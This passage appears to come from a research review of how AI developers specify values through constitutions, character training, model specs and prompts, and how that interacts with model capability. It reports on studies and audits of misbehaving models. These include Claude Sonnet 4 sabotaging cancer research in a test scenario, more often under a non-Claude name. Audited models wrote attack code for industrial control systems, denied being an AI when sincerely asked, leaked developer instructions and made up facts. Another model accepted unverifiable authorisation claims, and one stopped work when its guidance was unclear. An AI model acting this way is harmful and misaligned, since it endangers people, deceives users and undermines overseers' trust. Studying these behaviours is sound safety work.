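Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained characters into models that had already finished post-training, which is much cheaper. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The 11 characters included a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a loving one, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity and a malicious one. The training had three steps:

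1. The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in front of it. The small model answered the same prompts without it, and then trained to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
3. The small model wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, all in character. It then trained on these texts.

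To test how well the models kept their characters, the researchers told them, in eight wordings, to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A separate program predicted the character from each answer. Models given a character by a prompt often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity towards a trait, preserved the character much better in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in Qwen. Full character training was the most robust on average.

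In another test, the untrained model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued from there. The table's first two rows show how well the program identified the character from the continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows show how often another model judged the trained model's answers more coherent than those from prompting or steering.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
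|---|---|---|---|
| In character after steps 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after all three steps | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

These differences don't follow capability. Gemma, the smallest model, stayed in character as well as Llama. Qwen did worst, although it scored highest of the three on a general knowledge test before training. For Gemma, training was not clearly better than a prompt for coherence, since 57% is only about one standard error above an even split. The researchers had the impression that Gemma played prompted characters more realistically than the other two did. The three models come from three different families, so any of these results could reflect how a company trained its model.

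The characters were also familiar types, which the hypothesis predicts small models can learn. Before training, the three models' preferences among about 150 traits had an average rank correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving character, the correlation was 0.87, so models with quite different personalities ended up with very similar ones. Self-written material helped even the 4-billion-parameter model, whereas Zhang's 8-billion-parameter Llama had learned to produce strings of emojis from its own rewritten answers. Small models may be better at elaborating on a character than at criticising their own answers.

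Most of these tests measured how the models spoke more than what they did. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic models all declined, each in its own style. A model could likewise sound like a discreet solicitor and still reveal a client's plans. Maiya and colleagues also wrote every constitution in the first person, so their results can't show whether a list of rules would have worked as well.

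### Four moral outlooks in a 7-billion-parameter model

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether training on a narrow set of cases gives a model a whole moral outlook. They began with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then wrote four constitutions. Three were based on consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and rights; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. The fourth described an agent that exists to serve humans and defers to their authority.

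For each constitution, a 405-billion-parameter model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests. Mistral then trained on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Broad training covered many kinds of harm, while narrow training covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

Narrow training made the model safer in general, including against kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of its training data. Even the least successful narrow version gave unsafe answers at a rate about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's.

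The training also passed on the outlook behind the answers. The researchers asked each model whether it endorsed statements such as "I believe in always following a precise set of rules or moral law". Models trained on consequentialist answers about harassment or crime became more utilitarian and less deontological, and training on deontological answers had the opposite effect. If training had only selected a generally well-behaved assistant, the models should have given similar answers to these questions.

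Del Pinal and colleagues scored how clearly each model showed the expected outlook, on a simple scale from 2 to 8. The virtue model scored 8 after both broad and narrow training, though the original model already leaned towards virtue ethics. The subordinate model scored 4 and 5. This is roughly what the persona selection hypothesis predicts if pretraining text contains few coherent examples of a willing subordinate. But the broadly trained subordinate model mostly hedged on these questions and explicitly disagreed with deference only 5% of the time. Some questions were also about trusting experts, which isn't the same as serving humanity.

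The best constitution depended on how similar the test was to the training. After broad training, the virtue model was the safest overall, and the consequentialist and deontological models were about equal. After training only on harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest. In tests on misinformation, these three models did equally well after broad training, but the consequentialist model did worse than the other two after narrow training that excluded misinformation. A developer who chose a constitution by its results on familiar cases could therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

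The study shows that a model with 7 billion parameters can infer an outlook from a few hundred answers about a single subject, at least when a far larger model wrote the answers. It tested only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models learn an outlook more fully. The constitutions contained principles rather than character descriptions, so the experiment also illustrates how training on principles can produce something like an identity.

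### A character tied to a name

Two of Anthropic's findings suggest that a trained identity can remain partly separate from the model that has it. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name. The model behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, although it often misbehaved even as Claude. The researchers think that under another name the model moves away from the character shaped by safety training and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

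This matters to companies that build products on someone else's model, since they often rename it and give it a new personality. If a bank's system prompt tells Claude that it is "Ava", that may weaken the trained identity the bank was relying on. Rules and reasons taught as Claude's values could be weakened in the same way, while a norm that applies to any AI doing a certain job should depend less on the name.

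The persona selection hypothesis doesn't predict whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a stronger model. A stronger model might recognise that its values apply whatever its name is, which would shrink the effect. It might also play Ava more faithfully, including whatever it has learned to expect of an AI called Ava, which would enlarge the effect. The comparison involved only Claude Sonnet 4. Running the same scenario with the same names on models of several sizes would show which tendency is stronger.

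Developers can try to make the fallback safer, as Anthropic did by training on stories about well-behaved AIs in general. They can also try to keep the model from leaving its identity, as Reflection AI did with Beam, a model of 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward the model for maintaining that it was Beam, an AI assistant trained by Reflection, even when users tried to persuade it otherwise. The company treats identity, like safety, as something no instruction may override. The report doesn't compare Beam with a version that lacked this training, so it shows that a developer considers identity worth training at that size, but not that the training improves conduct.

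Anthropic also found that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hasn't fully adopted the Claude persona. The difference remained when they added high-quality answers in line with the constitution to the training data, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5.

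A more capable model can learn more about a character, so it should describe that character more accurately. The gap between describing a character and identifying with it suggests that identification is a separate step, and that greater capability alone had not brought it about by Opus 4.5. If a developer uses an identity framing, a strong model's excellent account of how a discreet adviser thinks is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep secrets.

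The gap is equally weak evidence of bad conduct. Unlike a question about Claude, a question about "you" may lead a model to discuss whether it has beliefs at all. Opus 4.5 showed the gap but never took the harmful action in Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests.

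## What deployed models and developers' practice show

Most of the training experiments used small models, or models of only one size. Commercial models cover a much wider range of capability, and their developers have trained them on written specifications for several generations. Newer models follow those specifications much better than older ones did, and some developers now advise customers to give their strongest models fewer instructions. Both facts seem to suggest that the best way to specify values depends on capability, but both have other explanations.

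### An audit of Anthropic's constitution

Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers split the constitution into 205 testable rules. For each rule, an automated auditor running on Claude Opus 4.5 invented a situation that might lead a model to break it. The auditor played the user for up to 30 turns and simulated the results of any tools the model used. Claude reviewed the conversations that looked like violations, and the researchers checked some by hand.

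| Model | Special training on the constitution | Confirmed violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 30 of 200 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 15 of 205 | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 9 of 204 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 7 of 238 | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 4 of 205 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 33 of 267 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 31 of 207 | 15.0% |

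More than half of the fall from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 came before the special training began. The change from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the first model with that training, is 2.9 percentage points, which is little more than one standard error and could be chance. The researchers think all of Anthropic's training methods probably helped somewhat, but they don't take the results as significant evidence that the special training made the difference.

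Capability alone doesn't explain the low rates either. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are strong models whose developers didn't train them to follow Anthropic's constitution, and they broke its rules about as often as Sonnet 4 did. Some of these violations probably reflect disagreements between the companies. When the researchers tested Sonnet 4.6 on OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, it told a user about a developer's private instructions. The Model Spec forbids this, but the constitution's emphasis on honesty favours it.

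A second search method found no clear improvement between generations. It looked for single messages that reliably made Claude models break any of the 55 most important rules. It found 101 violations in Sonnet 4.5 and 106 in Sonnet 4.6, and 93 in Opus 4.5 and 88 in Opus 4.6. These counts aren't rates, because the method concentrates on whatever works best against each model. Most of the newer models' violations were made-up facts and figures.

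The kinds of violations in the long conversations did change. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had both written code for attacking industrial control systems, which the constitution absolutely prohibits, but the 4.6 models didn't. Their remaining violations mostly involved conflicting norms. In four of its seven violations, Opus 4.6 denied being an AI. Under the constitution, Claude should never deny this to someone who sincerely asks, but it should also lean towards following the instructions of the company deploying it, which had told it to pose as a human employee. The researchers suggest that such failures may be problems with the specification. If so, ranking the two norms clearly might help more than switching between rules and reasons.

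### OpenAI's own figures

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one conversation, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

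| | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-5 | GPT-4o: 72% | o3: 80% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 Instant: 82% | GPT-5 Thinking: 89% |
| Later | GPT-5.3 Instant: 84% | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 87% |

Compliance rose substantially up to GPT-5 and then levelled off. The two-point drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking is about one standard error. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers, which may have raised its score. The test uses simple, everyday requests, so it gives little information about how models behave under pressure.

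The researchers who audited the constitution also tested GPT models on the Model Spec, using their adversarial method. Violations fell from 11.7% in GPT-4o to 5.1% in GPT-5, 3.9% in GPT-5.1 and 3.6% in GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning. (Elsewhere they give lower rates for the three newer models, in the same order.)

### Why these trends don't isolate form

A company that trains all its models on one document keeps F, the form of specification, fixed in the first section's equation, Y = a + bC + cF + dCF. Each unit of capability then changes the violation rate by b + dF. Data from that company's models can't separate b, the benefit of capability under any form, from d, the extra benefit under this form.

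Comparing two companies also lets us compare two ways of specifying values. In the adversarial audit, violations fell more than sevenfold from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 and about threefold from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's document relies more on reasons and judgment, but the larger drop doesn't establish that capability helps more when values are specified that way. The two series tested different rules, started from models of different ages, and used different auditors (Opus 4.5 in one and Sonnet 4.5 in the other). Within each company, training data and methods also changed along with capability.

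The documents changed as well. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI recalls on the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) that an early version of the spec may have allowed white lies, which the current version rules out. A model trained under the old policy could tell a white lie and fail a test it would once have passed. OpenAI calls the effect of judging older models by newer policies small but gives no estimate, which it could get by scoring each model against the version in force at its release.

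Scores from different audits can't be combined into a longer trend either. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, used its own prompts and scoring. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 84% on Anthropic's earlier constitution and GPT-4.1 an average of 79%.

### Small and large models of one generation

Comparing a developer's small and large models from the same generation would remove some of these problems, because both would have the same document. It still couldn't separate b from d for the document as a whole. But specifications mix forms, so researchers could compare results by type of clause. If small models followed the hard rules as well as large ones but did much worse where the document calls for judgment, that would be some evidence that judgment depends more on capability than following rules does. This comparison would require clauses that are about equally difficult in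 other respects.

Few public figures compare how closely larger and smaller models follow their specifications. The adversarial audit offers one pair, in which Sonnet 4.6 did one percentage point better than the more expensive Opus 4.6, a difference of less than one standard error. Wolfe, when asked about GPT-5.4 mini and nano, said that small models had been "pretty aligned" but gave no numbers. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications. If they reported this separately for each model size, readers could compare larger and smaller models.

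Reasoning models offer a partial substitute. GPT-5 Thinking complied with the Model Spec seven points more often than GPT-5 Instant, a difference of more than three standard errors. Wolfe says thinking models do better because they are smarter and because OpenAI trains them partly with deliberative alignment, so the comparison mixes capability with training. Changing the reasoning effort of a single model avoids this. GPT-5.2 broke 7.1% of the Model Spec rules in the audit with low effort and 3.6% with medium effort, but these are only 14 and 7 violations, so the difference could be due to chance.

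Anthropic's most capable models don't always behave best. Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, though less than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation, which take judgment to assess, somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability mainly improved judgment, though one model isn't enough to establish a pattern.

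### Prompting advice for weaker and stronger models

Developers also publish advice on prompting their models. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares a reasoning model to a senior co-worker who can work from a goal, and a GPT model to a junior one who does best with explicit instructions.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the clearest contrast between model sizes within one generation. It warns that GPT-5.4 mini and nano are less likely than larger models to infer missing steps or resolve ambiguity, so their prompts are often longer and more explicit. For mini, it recommends putting critical rules first, numbering the steps and stating when the model should ask, abstain or proceed. A developer who wants mini to keep client information confidential might tell it to check who is asking, look for the client's written consent, and decline if there is none. The guide's suggested prompt outline includes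 a critical rule, edge cases and an example, but no reasons for the rule.

OpenAI tells developers to send ambiguous tasks to a stronger model instead of writing ever longer prompts for nano. It also advises against relying on "you MUST" alone with mini. That advice is consistent with GPT-5 nano's poor score under the strictest wording in *IH-BENCHMARK*.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, a guide to a newer and stronger model, recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. It says old prompts often specify too much because earlier models needed more help, and that the extra detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. This resembles Khan's Prompting Inversion. However, the guide keeps words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for safety rules and actions that should never happen, which would presumably include revealing clients' secrets. The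 advice to use fewer rules is mostly about how to do a task, so it offers little guidance on how to specify values.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67% in a sample of internal tests on coding agents. OpenAI calls these ranges directional. The leaner prompts had fewer repeated instructions and examples and simpler tool descriptions, so the gain may have come from removing clutter rather than rules. OpenAI doesn't report the same test on a weaker model, which might have gained just as much.

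Later guides do more than recommend fewer instructions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows longer instructions better than earlier models but is also more sensitive to them, and it may stop work when guidance is unclear or conflicting. OpenAI advises developers to check their instruction files and state which instructions take priority. This supports ranking rules, which developers can do without removing any. McMillan, by contrast, found that a contradictory rule made almost no difference to whether Claude models followed the original one.

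OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* still offers long blocks of explicit instructions for OpenAI's strongest models, including a list of four coding rules, but it gives reasons for some of its instructions. For example, it requires the final answer to make sense by itself because the interface hides earlier progress updates once the answer appears. A model given this reason can work out that its final answer should repeat a warning it gave in an update.

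Advice on giving a model an identity varies less with capability. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for all current Claude models, recommends giving Claude a role and says even one sentence makes a difference. OpenAI recommends a clear persona for GPT-5.4's writing and a short personality description for GPT-5.5 in conversational products, but warns that personality can't replace clear goals. Both companies present identity mainly as a way to set tone and focus.

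All of this is weak evidence. OpenAI says the techniques in its GPT-5.1 guide come from extensive internal testing and work with business partners, but outsiders can't check how many prompts it tried or which models it compared. Developers also want customers to move to new models, and a model that needs less instruction is easier to sell. The guides mostly aim to improve coding, research and customer service, and a prompt that helps with these could still make a model worse at keeping information confidential.

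### Different instructions for different models

The published documents distinguish between types of model and ages of user, rather than between weak and strong models. Developers might write separate specifications for weak and strong models if they believed the two needed values in different forms. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic wrote its constitution for its "mainline, general-purpose models", which leaves open what Anthropic uses for specialised ones. OpenAI's Model Spec adds safeguards for users under 18. Wolfe discussed how well GPT-5.4 mini and nano follow the Model Spec without mentioning a separate version for them.

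Anthropic appears to vary the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, by model. A newsletter author captured the prompts and published the results in Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*. The prompt for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 was 2,094 words long and included rules such as "don't add error handling". The prompt for the more capable Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off, and Fable 5 had a similarly shortened prompt.

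Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss" on its coding tests. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic says in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples tend to constrain the new models, and that the company now tries to steer them with context instead of hard rules.

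This is the closest any developer is known to have come to matching the form of a model's instructions to its capability. But an unchanged score shows only that the strong models no longer needed the rules. Anthropic may have kept the long prompt for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 because it already worked. Running both prompts on Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5 would test whether, in coding, the weaker model does better with the long prompt and the stronger one with the short prompt.

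Even if coding prompts showed a clear crossover, it might not extend to values. Rules about comments and error handling concern technique, which a better programmer needs less help with. Askell and Carlsmith want all of Anthropic's other guidance to be consistent with the constitution, so a shorter coding prompt shouldn't change what Claude is supposed to care about.
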